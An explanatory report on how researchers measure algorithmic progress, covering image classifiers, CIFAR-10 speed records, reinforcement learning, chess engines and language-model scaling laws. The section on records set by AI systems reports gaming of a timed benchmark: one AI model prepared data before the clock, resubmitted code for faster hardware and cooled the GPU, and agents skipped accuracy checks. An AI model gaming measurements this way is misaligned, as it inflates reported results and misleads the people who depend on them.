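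Examples that researchers choose afterwards appear to show much faster progress. One list, compiled to illustrate fast progress in SAT solving, includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on hardware that Grace could not identify. She also quotes a claim that better algorithms made one kind of physics simulation ten million times faster from 1970 to 1995, on top of a thousandfold gain from hardware. That claim comes from a report arguing for more support for such simulations. Grace gives more weight to competitions because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which will improve.

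In some of her domains, she could not cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. The largest number anyone had factored, for example, grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing power spent on these records also rose about 10,000-fold.

### Algorithms found by AI systems

AI systems can now search for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. A language model alters some of the better programs in a pool, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and low-level routines for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic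 Encryption on TPUs* (2026) extends the approach to a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

The practical gain from such a discovery depends on how much of the total work it affects. If a routine accounts for 10% of a program's running time and an AI system makes it take 20% less time, the program takes only 2% less time. If the new routine only uses the chip more efficiently, as FlashAttention does, the saving does not count as algorithmic progress.

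Benchmark results are hard to convert into compute savings. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on one company's system. However, the goal of many such problems is a better mathematical construction, so a higher score does not mean that any program runs faster.

The search also takes human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. And the method needs evaluations that take little time and compute. Scoring a sorting program takes moments, but scoring a new way to train a large language model requires at least one training run.

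### Why machine learning needs a different method

Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer to a precisely defined problem. This excludes tasks such as finding the edges of objects in an image, where no exact answer exists, so the rates of improvement they found are not evidence about neural networks. Sherry and Thompson do suggest that algorithmic progress has been especially important in machine learning because of its large datasets.

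For a neural network, a researcher can count the operations in one training step but cannot prove how many steps, parameters or examples the network will need to reach, for example, 90% accuracy. These numbers depend on the data and many training choices. A scaling law fitted to older methods may not hold for a new one. Researchers therefore have to train models with old and new methods to the same result and compare the FLOP used, or estimate the trend statistically from systems that others have trained.

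Measuring progress in SAT and integer programming solvers also requires experiments, but the results are easier to compare than those of AI models because two solvers that find the optimal answer to the same problem have done the same job. Image classifiers with the same 90% accuracy may fail on different images, and language models with the same loss may differ in how well they write code, so the measured gain in AI depends on the test.

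## Image classification: the compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown obtained their 44-fold gain for image classifiers by measuring how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that progress was almost twice as fast.

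### The fixed-threshold method

The method starts with a benchmark and a score that an older model reached on it. Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images, and a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which AlexNet reached when they retrained it. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet's developers had reported 83.0%, possibly with a more favourable test procedure.

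The compute each later model needs to reach that score is the number of training passes through the images, multiplied by the number of images and the FLOP per image. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 open-source models, including AlexNet, with nearly the same settings and recorded the pass on which each one reached the score. For EfficientNet-b0, they got the number of passes from its developers.

The last step is to keep only the models that set a new low for compute and fit a trend to them.

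| Model | Year | Passes needed | Compute per image (AlexNet = 1) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.51 | 44× |

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 4 passes over the training data instead of 90 and about half the compute per image, which together give the 44-fold reduction in training compute. GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes that its total training compute was still lower.

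Many newer models do not appear in the trend because they did not reduce the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%. VGG-11, for example, had a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but took about 1.4 times as much compute to reach that level.

Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, or about 1.7× a year. This is close to the average implied by a 44-fold fall over seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months and a little over. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so training a model as good as AlexNet would have become almost 500 times cheaper.

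The price of training can fall even faster than the compute it needs. DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition, invited entrants to train image classifiers to a set accuracy as quickly or as cheaply as possible. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes an early attempt to reach its target of 93% accuracy on ImageNet. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cost of reaching this target fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the FLOP needed for about the same accuracy fell tenfold over a longer period. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of chips must account for much of the difference.

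### How firm the 44-fold figure is

AlexNet's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.1% during its last 28 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold gain, and the halving time would have been about two months longer.

The training settings of the newer models matter more. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and the standard schedule cuts it tenfold after 30 passes. Many models matched AlexNet immediately after this cut, on pass 31. A smoother schedule let them match it sooner and often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Developers usually tune a model for its best final score, so how quickly it reaches a much lower score can be partly accidental.

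More tuning could only have increased the gains of the newer models. The copy of AlexNet also probably started from better initial parameters than the original, which would have made the old method look more efficient than it was. Both points suggest that the estimate of 44 is too low. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the compute used by the automated searches that helped design EfficientNet, much as the apparent gain from distillation can leave out the teacher model's compute.

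Hernandez and Brown worried that the result might depend heavily on the chosen score, so they repeated the comparison for ResNet-50, a 2015 network with a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They reported a tenfold fall in compute over four years and a halving time of 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. (A tenfold fall in four years actually implies a halving time of about 14 months, so at least one of the published numbers is imprecise.)

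### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the choice of threshold matters much more than this check suggests. To see why, take an invented example in which an old method has an error rate of 15% + 25% × C^−0.2, where C is compute in some convenient unit, and a new method lowers the 15% floor to 10% and changes nothing else.

| Accuracy threshold | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
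|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13 | 3 | 4× |
| 80% | 3,125 | 98 | 32× |
| 84% | 9.8 million | 1,256 | 7,776× |
| 86% | unreachable | 9,537 | undefined |

Every row compares the same two methods. At 70% accuracy, the old method is far below its maximum accuracy, so it can match the new method with modestly more compute. An easy threshold therefore gives a low estimate of progress. As the threshold approaches the old method's maximum accuracy, the compute it needs grows without bound, and almost all of the improvement appears to come from the algorithm.

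Easy thresholds can also understate the benefit of new methods that work best at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern type of image classifier, performed poorly when given the same compute as a network from 1989. A comparison at that scale would miss any advantage the newer design has in large training runs.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet to show how much the threshold matters. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, and AlexNet's was about 63%.

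| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Equivalent factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving times differ by a factor of more than ten, but almost all of the spread comes from the hardest threshold. For thresholds from 60% to 84%, they differ by a factor of only 1.4.

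The result for 88% follows from their statistical model, in which the number of training images limits the accuracy achievable with any amount of compute. With the published parameters and the standard ImageNet training set, the limit is about 86% for 2012 methods and 88% for 2022 methods. Close to the limit, a slight improvement in method saves an enormous amount of compute, so the last row does not mean that training became 250,000 times more efficient each year.

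### A rate fitted to 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu did not choose a single threshold for their main estimate. They collected 124 ImageNet models from published papers, taking at most three from each, and estimated training compute mainly from each model's architecture, the number of training images and the number of passes over them. They left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported results seemed unreliable, and models designed by automated search, which were likely to scale differently.

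They then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. If a later model was more accurate than its compute and data would predict, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed halves every 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5× reduction per year, with a range of 1.4× to 10×.

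The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two results are compatible. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference, but neither is convincing. The first, that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, doesn't fit their own table, which gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy. That threshold is slightly easier than AlexNet's, yet the halving time still implies progress about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured.

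Their second reason is that re-implemented older models benefit from newer software libraries, which makes the old methods look better. Like FlashAttention, such libraries mostly save time rather than FLOP, so they could matter only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from GPU-hours. Differences in samples and methods probably explain more of the gap. One study retrained models and kept only those that needed the least compute, while the other fitted an average trend to models that developers had mostly built for high accuracy.

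The fit is fragile because very different sets of parameters matched the data almost equally well, and the researchers had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the estimates stable. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models from the early years to detect a change. Their result is an average for roughly 2012 to 2022 and gives little evidence of whether progress sped up or slowed within that decade.

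### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting gains

The formula separates two effects of better algorithms. A compute-augmenting improvement has the same effect as more training compute, and a data-augmenting improvement has the same effect as more training images. Both terms refer to improvements in the method, not to collecting better images.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 a year and the effective number of images by about 1.5. The compute figure differs from the 2.5× above because they averaged growth rates in one case and doubling times in the other. The 95% interval for images runs from 0.6 to 3.8, so the estimate is consistent with no data-augmenting progress. When they compared pairs of well-known models, compute-augmenting improvements contributed 4 to 11 times as much to the gain in accuracy as data-augmenting ones.

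This is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's finding that EfficientNet-b0 owed most of its advantage to needing fewer passes over the training images, which they called "data efficiency". The two papers use "data" differently. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a model that learns from 4 passes instead of 90 uses less compute but the same amount of data, because it still trains on the same 1.28 million images.

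### Speed records on CIFAR-10

More recent evidence comes from public contests to train small image classifiers quickly. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. The DAWNBench contest set a target of 94% accuracy, and programmers have kept competing to reach it quickly since the contest ended in 2020.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) converts earlier results into seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The conversion matters because entrants could also save time by using more chips. Stanford DAWN lists a December 2019 entry that took 10 seconds on eight GPUs, which Jordan converts to 32 A100-seconds. A simpler 2019 method by a developer named Page took more elapsed time but needed only about 10.4 A100-seconds.

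| Method | Time on one A100 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Page, 2019 | about 10.4 seconds | not given |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 seconds | not given |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 seconds | 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Jordan, later version | 2.59 seconds | 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Hiverge | 1.98 seconds | not given |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1.83 seconds | not given |

The time fell by a factor of 5.7 in about seven years, halving roughly every 33 months. That is much slower than either ImageNet estimate, even though part of the gain came from using the chip more efficiently. For example, Jordan's own method initially took 3.83 seconds, and compiling the code for the GPU cut that by 14% without changing the number of FLOP.

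The slow pace is weak evidence of a general slowdown, because the series starts with a method that its developer had already optimised for speed. AlexNet's developers were trying to win on accuracy, which left later methods much more room to reduce compute. The records also depend on a small group of enthusiasts.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Jordan notes that the best CIFAR-10 method of 2011 reached 80.5% accuracy and used 26 times as many FLOP as his 94% method. A 26-fold fall in 13 years corresponds to a halving time of about 33 months. This rate understates progress at 80.5% accuracy, because his method would reach that level before the end of its training run.

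Part of Jordan's gain comes from extra computation after training. His program bases each prediction on six slightly altered copies of the test image, and without them its accuracy falls to 93.2%. The timed run includes this computation, but a user would have to repeat it for every new image.

The recent improvement is larger for the harder target of 96% accuracy. Jordan's first method for this target used 7.2 × 10^15 FLOP, and a later version listed in his *cifar10-airbench* used 3.1 × 10^15. This is a 2.3-fold reduction, compared with 1.2-fold between his two methods for 94%. The standard training procedure in most CIFAR-10 studies needs 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP to reach 96%, about ten times as much as the newer method.

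### Records set by AI systems

AI systems have recently begun to improve these records. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum, a group developing a benchmark for AI research, describes asking three AI models to speed up Hiverge's program. Two failed, but the third, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the time by 7.6%, mainly by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. This technique was already common in fast ImageNet training, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records.

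The automated timer had shown a much larger improvement of 22%, and a leaderboard without an audit would have reported that overstated figure. In its audit, Fulcrum found that the model had prepared data before the clock started, resubmitted code to try to get a faster machine, and let the GPU cool down before timed runs.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a smaller speedup at 96% accuracy, from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. AI agents cut the number of passes from 45 to 42, but they also skipped most of the accuracy checks during training, which saves time without making the model learn faster.

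### Newer estimates for vision

Training methods for image generators have also improved greatly, although the gains are not directly comparable with those in classification. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) combined several recent techniques in a model with 130 million parameters. After 400,000 training steps, the model scored 3.49 on a measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. An earlier method scored 5.9 with a model five times as large and ten times as many steps. According to the paper, most new techniques are tested only against an old baseline, which leaves out the gains from other recent work. The paper gives no yearly rate of improvement.

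There appears to be no newer fitted rate for image classification. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months. Both rates come from models released in 2022 or earlier.

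## Games and reinforcement learning: experience as well as compute

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards such as points, and adjusts its parameters to make rewarding actions more likely. The image classifiers in the previous section all trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, but a game-playing agent generates its own training data by playing. Progress can therefore mean that an agent needs less compute or less play to reach a given score.

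*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an agent needs to reach a fixed score. A sample is one step of experience, such as one frame of a game. Samples are cheap in a simulator, and one system Dorner cites could generate a billion frames for $25. But a robot has to collect its samples in real time and may break while doing so, which can make experience a tighter limit than compute.

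### Trading compute for experience

An agent that stores its experience can learn from the same frame many times, which reduces the play it needs but adds computation. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 agent for Atari video games, more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating its network more often for each frame it played. Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in compute per sample for this kind of tuning. An agent that needs a tenth of the frames but 32 times the compute per frame uses 3.2 times as much compute in total.

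Most of the improvements Dorner studied added far less compute than this. Even so, a doubling of sample efficiency does not show that training compute has halved.

Developers can also use more experience to save time. DQN, an Atari agent from 2015, took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames per game. In 2019, MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, using tens of specialised chips. It finished in a nineteenth of the time with 100 times as many frames, though it also reached much higher scores.

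### Atari games and simulated bodies

Dorner fixed a score and tracked how many samples agents needed to reach it, much as Hernandez and Brown did with compute. He took the numbers from training curves in published papers and did not retrain the agents. For each publication date, he recorded the lowest number of samples any agent had needed so far, then fitted an exponential trend. Papers that set no record still counted as data points, so periods of stagnation lowered the estimated rate of progress.

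The tasks came from three benchmarks. One consists of 57 Atari games, and Dorner summarised performance on them by the median human-normalised score, where 0% means random play and 100% means human performance. In the other two, an agent controls a simulated body, for example to make it walk. Some agents receive the body's exact state, while others work from images.

| Task | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Equivalent factor per year |
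|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6× to 2.3× |
| Control from exact states | 5 to 24 months | 1.4× to 5.3× |
| Control from images | 4 to 9 months | 2.5× to 8× |

The range in each row comes from using different scores or tasks. On Atari, the doubling time was 11 months for matching DQN and 18 months for matching C51, a stronger agent from 2017. The C51 estimate is weak because the record changed only once in three years.

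The fast rate for control from images is also doubtful. That benchmark dates only from 2018, and many of its developers were explicitly trying to save samples. If the trend for one walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

Tuning may account for part of the measured progress. The gain in Rainbow's sample efficiency came from new settings for an existing method, and developers of earlier agents had little reason to look for such settings. Dorner could not retune the old agents to see how well they would have done.

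The highest Atari scores depended heavily on more play. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount of training per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion frames. At normal speed, 200 million frames take about 39 days to play and 90 billion take about 48 years. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but the frame counts imply days.) The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited play, and every 23 months when agents were limited to 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

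MuZero reached a median of 731% of human performance in 2019, using 200 million frames. Dorner could not find its training curve, so he left it out of his sample-efficiency trend, which may therefore understate progress. By 2020, some researchers were working on agents that trained on fewer than 10 million frames, while Agent57's developers aimed to beat the human score on all 57 games. The median is a poor measure of progress toward that goal, because it can rise without any improvement on the hardest games.

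### Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess has a much longer record. Traditional chess programs search through possible moves and score the resulting positions using rules that programmers wrote. They need no training, so researchers measure the compute they use during a game. These measurements are evidence about better algorithms in general, but not about training efficiency.

The Elo rating measures chess players' strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that Go programs gained about one stone (Go's unit of handicap) a year over three decades. She attributed roughly half of the progress in each game to hardware, but the evidence was noisy. In one comparison, doubling a processor's speed seemed to add 0 to 30 Elo points, while chess programmers'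 rule of thumb was 60.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which covers chess, Go and three other applications, finds that computing power grew faster than hardware improved because developers spent more on it.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested a modern chess program with the computing power of older machines. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated his analysis with better speed measurements and moved the date to 1997. Chess programs did not actually reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006, so the better algorithm was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

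The second analysis also shows how the value of extra compute changes with scale. In each row of the table, Stockfish 8 has a sixteenth of the compute it has in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 |

A software improvement worth 100 Elo points is equivalent to about 17 times the compute at the loss in the table's first step, but only 1.4 times at the loss in its last step. The same gain in playing strength can therefore give very different compute multipliers, just as a given fall in a language model's loss can.

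In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reported the opposite experiment. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Software efficiency therefore doubled five times in eight years, or once every 19 months. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, or three doublings.

In Elo points, the split between hardware and algorithms depends on how the ratings are measured. Running Stockfish 3 on hardware eight times as fast gained it 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a list that compares many programs, but only 30% of the 631-point gap when Stockfish versions play each other. Hippke therefore attributes 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less. The factor of 32 also leaves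 out the compute used to train the neural network that Stockfish has used since version 12.

Part of the software gain may come from adapting programs to faster computers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a test for this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). It compares how much less compute a new program needs to reach an old program's level with how much more compute the old program needs to reach the new one's. If the second factor is much larger, part of the new program's advantage comes from being designed for faster hardware.

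Hippke's experiments do not answer the question, because they use different pairs of programs and cover different periods. He also played Rebel 6, a 1990s program, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows it is much weaker but not how much compute it would need to catch up.

### Go and Dota 2

Programs that learn by playing against themselves do much of their computation before the game starts. A commenter on Christiano's question gives the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. The commenter says older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. A comparison of compute per move would leave out the compute used to train KataGo.

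Hernandez and Brown made two comparisons of training compute, one of them between DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by self-play, and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaZero came about a year later and used 4.4 times less compute for its whole training run. It matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it needed about 8 times less compute (4.4 × 700,000/390,000) to reach the same level. This corresponds to a halving time of four months.

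The other comparison concerns OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained a new version, Rerun, from scratch, and it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. The two versions were two months apart, so the halving time is 25 days. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 15,000 in a year.

But OpenAI Five is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate. Its developers repeatedly changed the network during the original ten months of training, whereas Rerun started with the final design. The original system also had to adapt to changes in the game about every two weeks. Some of the fivefold reduction in compute therefore came from not having to develop the network during training or adapt to a changing game, and Hernandez and Brown could not say how much.

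They caution that both results reflect short bursts of work by single research groups. Still, a further threefold gain in Go and fivefold gain in Dota 2 over five years would have brought both above the rate they found for image classification.

### Slopes and ceilings in language model training

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for this stage, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

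Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared training recipes in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A recipe is a combination of choices such as the batch size and the formula for turning rewards into parameter updates. For each one, they tracked how often an 8-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems held out from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

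R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Some choices mainly affect the slope. Replacing the update formula in ScaleRL, the researchers' best recipe, with an older one lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 and left the ceiling about the same. Better coordination between the chips that generate answers and those that update the model also sped up training, partly by reducing idle time. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so their efficiency gains include savings that a FLOP count would leave out.

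Other choices raise the ceiling. In an early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same change made little difference to ScaleRL on a model of the same size, so an innovation's benefit can depend on the rest of the recipe.

A recipe can be slower at first and still reach a higher ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but increased M from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. The table applies the published curves to both versions, assuming that each starts with a 20% success rate.

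| Success rate | GPU-hours, shorter answers | GPU-hours, longer answers | Gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,500 | 10,100 | 0.24× |
| 55% | 6,400 | 22,500 | 0.28× |
| 60% | 17,400 | 35,800 | 0.48× |
| 60.8% | 40,600 | 40,100 | 1.0× |
| 62% | unreachable | 50,200 | undefined |

No single multiplier describes this change. In a short experiment, longer answers look like a fourfold loss of efficiency, but only they can reach 62%. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend raising the ceiling first, then improving efficiency. The exact crossover point is uncertain because it depends on the assumed starting rate and because the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points between repeated runs.

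It is also uncertain how often the ceiling matters in practice. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most compute budgets. Several research groups instead fit a straight line, which has no ceiling, to performance against the logarithm of compute. Both kinds of curve fit the data almost perfectly within the range tested.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run supports the idea that the success rate has a ceiling, at least for one model and one set of problems. They fitted curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, while an S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%. The actual rate levelled off near 65%.

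A larger model can raise that limit. With the same recipe, a mixture-of-experts model had a limit of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

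## Language model pretraining: progress as a time term in a scaling law

The most widely used estimate for language models, that the compute needed halves every 8 months, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues adapted the approach Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. They fitted one formula to language models published between 2012 and 2023 and calculated the rate of progress from its coefficients.

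Ho's blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this approach in effect averages over many performance thresholds, so the result does not depend on choosing one. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Adding the year to the scaling law

The starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

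L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra training data, and that this effect grows exponentially. They therefore replaced N and D with "effective" quantities:

N_eff = N × e^(gt)

D_eff = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, g is the yearly growth rate of parameter efficiency, and h is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. If h were 0.69, for example, a dataset of a given size would be worth twice as much each year, because e^0.69 is about 2. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

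L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−agt) + (B/D^b) × e^(−bht)

Each penalty now shrinks as developers scale up and as time passes. The loss, parameter count, training set size and publication date are known for every language model in the sample. Fitting the formula to these values gives the exponent a and the time coefficient ag, and dividing ag by a gives g. The same division for data gives h.

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, or C × e^((g+h)t). The two growth rates add up, and the halving time in years is

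T = ln 2 / (g + h)

The table applies these steps to the coefficients in the first version of the paper.

| | Time coefficient | Exponent | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter efficiency | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 11.8 years |
| Data efficiency | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Effective compute | | | 0.96 | 8.7 months |

This is close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report, the median from refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data.

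With size and data held fixed, a year of progress lowers the data penalty by about 3.5% and the parameter penalty by 0.4%. These small changes are equivalent to a 2.6-fold gain in compute because the scaling exponents are small, which means that scaling up lowers the loss very slowly. The result is therefore sensitive to the exponents. If the time coefficient stayed the same, the doubling time of data efficiency would be about 5 months with the data exponent at the low end of its 95% confidence interval (0.023) and about 14 months at the high end (0.062).

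The exponents are also far below the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured in controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data may explain the gap. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

### What the formula assumes

In the formula, efficiency grows at a constant rate. As a partial check, Ho and colleagues estimated separate rates before and after each of several cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to detect a modest one.

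In this model, efficiency also depends only on the date, so every developer has equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) calls this "hard to believe if taken literally" and argues that differences between laboratories could bias the estimate in either direction.

A third assumption is that the exponents stay fixed, so a year's progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. This also assumes that LSTMs follow the same scaling law as Transformers, though Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to Transformers. Ho and colleagues tried formulas that relaxed the assumption of fixed exponents and found little benefit, but Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of the efficiency gain to innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

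### The sample and the candidate formulas

The researchers measured loss on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Papers usually report these results as perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L nats, so a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20.

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. Only 231 models had all the information the formula needs. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate. They excluded models that looked up text while answering. They also excluded distilled models, which avoids the problem of leaving out the teacher model's compute.

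They then compared about 90 candidates, combining 15 versions of the formula with several settings of a penalty that discourages large coefficients. The versions differed in whether progress affected parameters, data or both, whether the constants varied between benchmarks, and whether the exponents could change over time.

The researchers chose between them using leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the sample, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. A formula that merely fits noise does badly on this test. The table gives the lowest average squared error for five versions, all with separate constants for each benchmark.

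| Form of progress | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| In both parameter and data efficiency (preferred) | 0.0486 |
| In data efficiency only | 0.0487 |
| In parameter efficiency only | 0.0493 |
| Through changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| None | 0.0631 |

Including progress in efficiency cuts the error by about 23%, which is evidence of some improvement over time that scale does not explain. The preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in the losses it was used to predict. A more complicated version did slightly better, but Ho and colleagues chose the simpler one because it gives a single rate of progress for all three benchmarks.

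They also tried a formula that used total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. It implied that a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. It gave a halving time of 1 to 5 months, and its predictions were far worse than the others', so they rejected it.

### The 8-month halving time

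The preferred formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the first version rounds these figures to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate in several ways.

| Variation | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Best split between parameters and data | 8.6 | 4.5 to 14.5 |
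| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Adjustment for similar models in the same paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Repeated passes counted as data, unknown cases treated as one pass | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Repeated passes counted as data, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |

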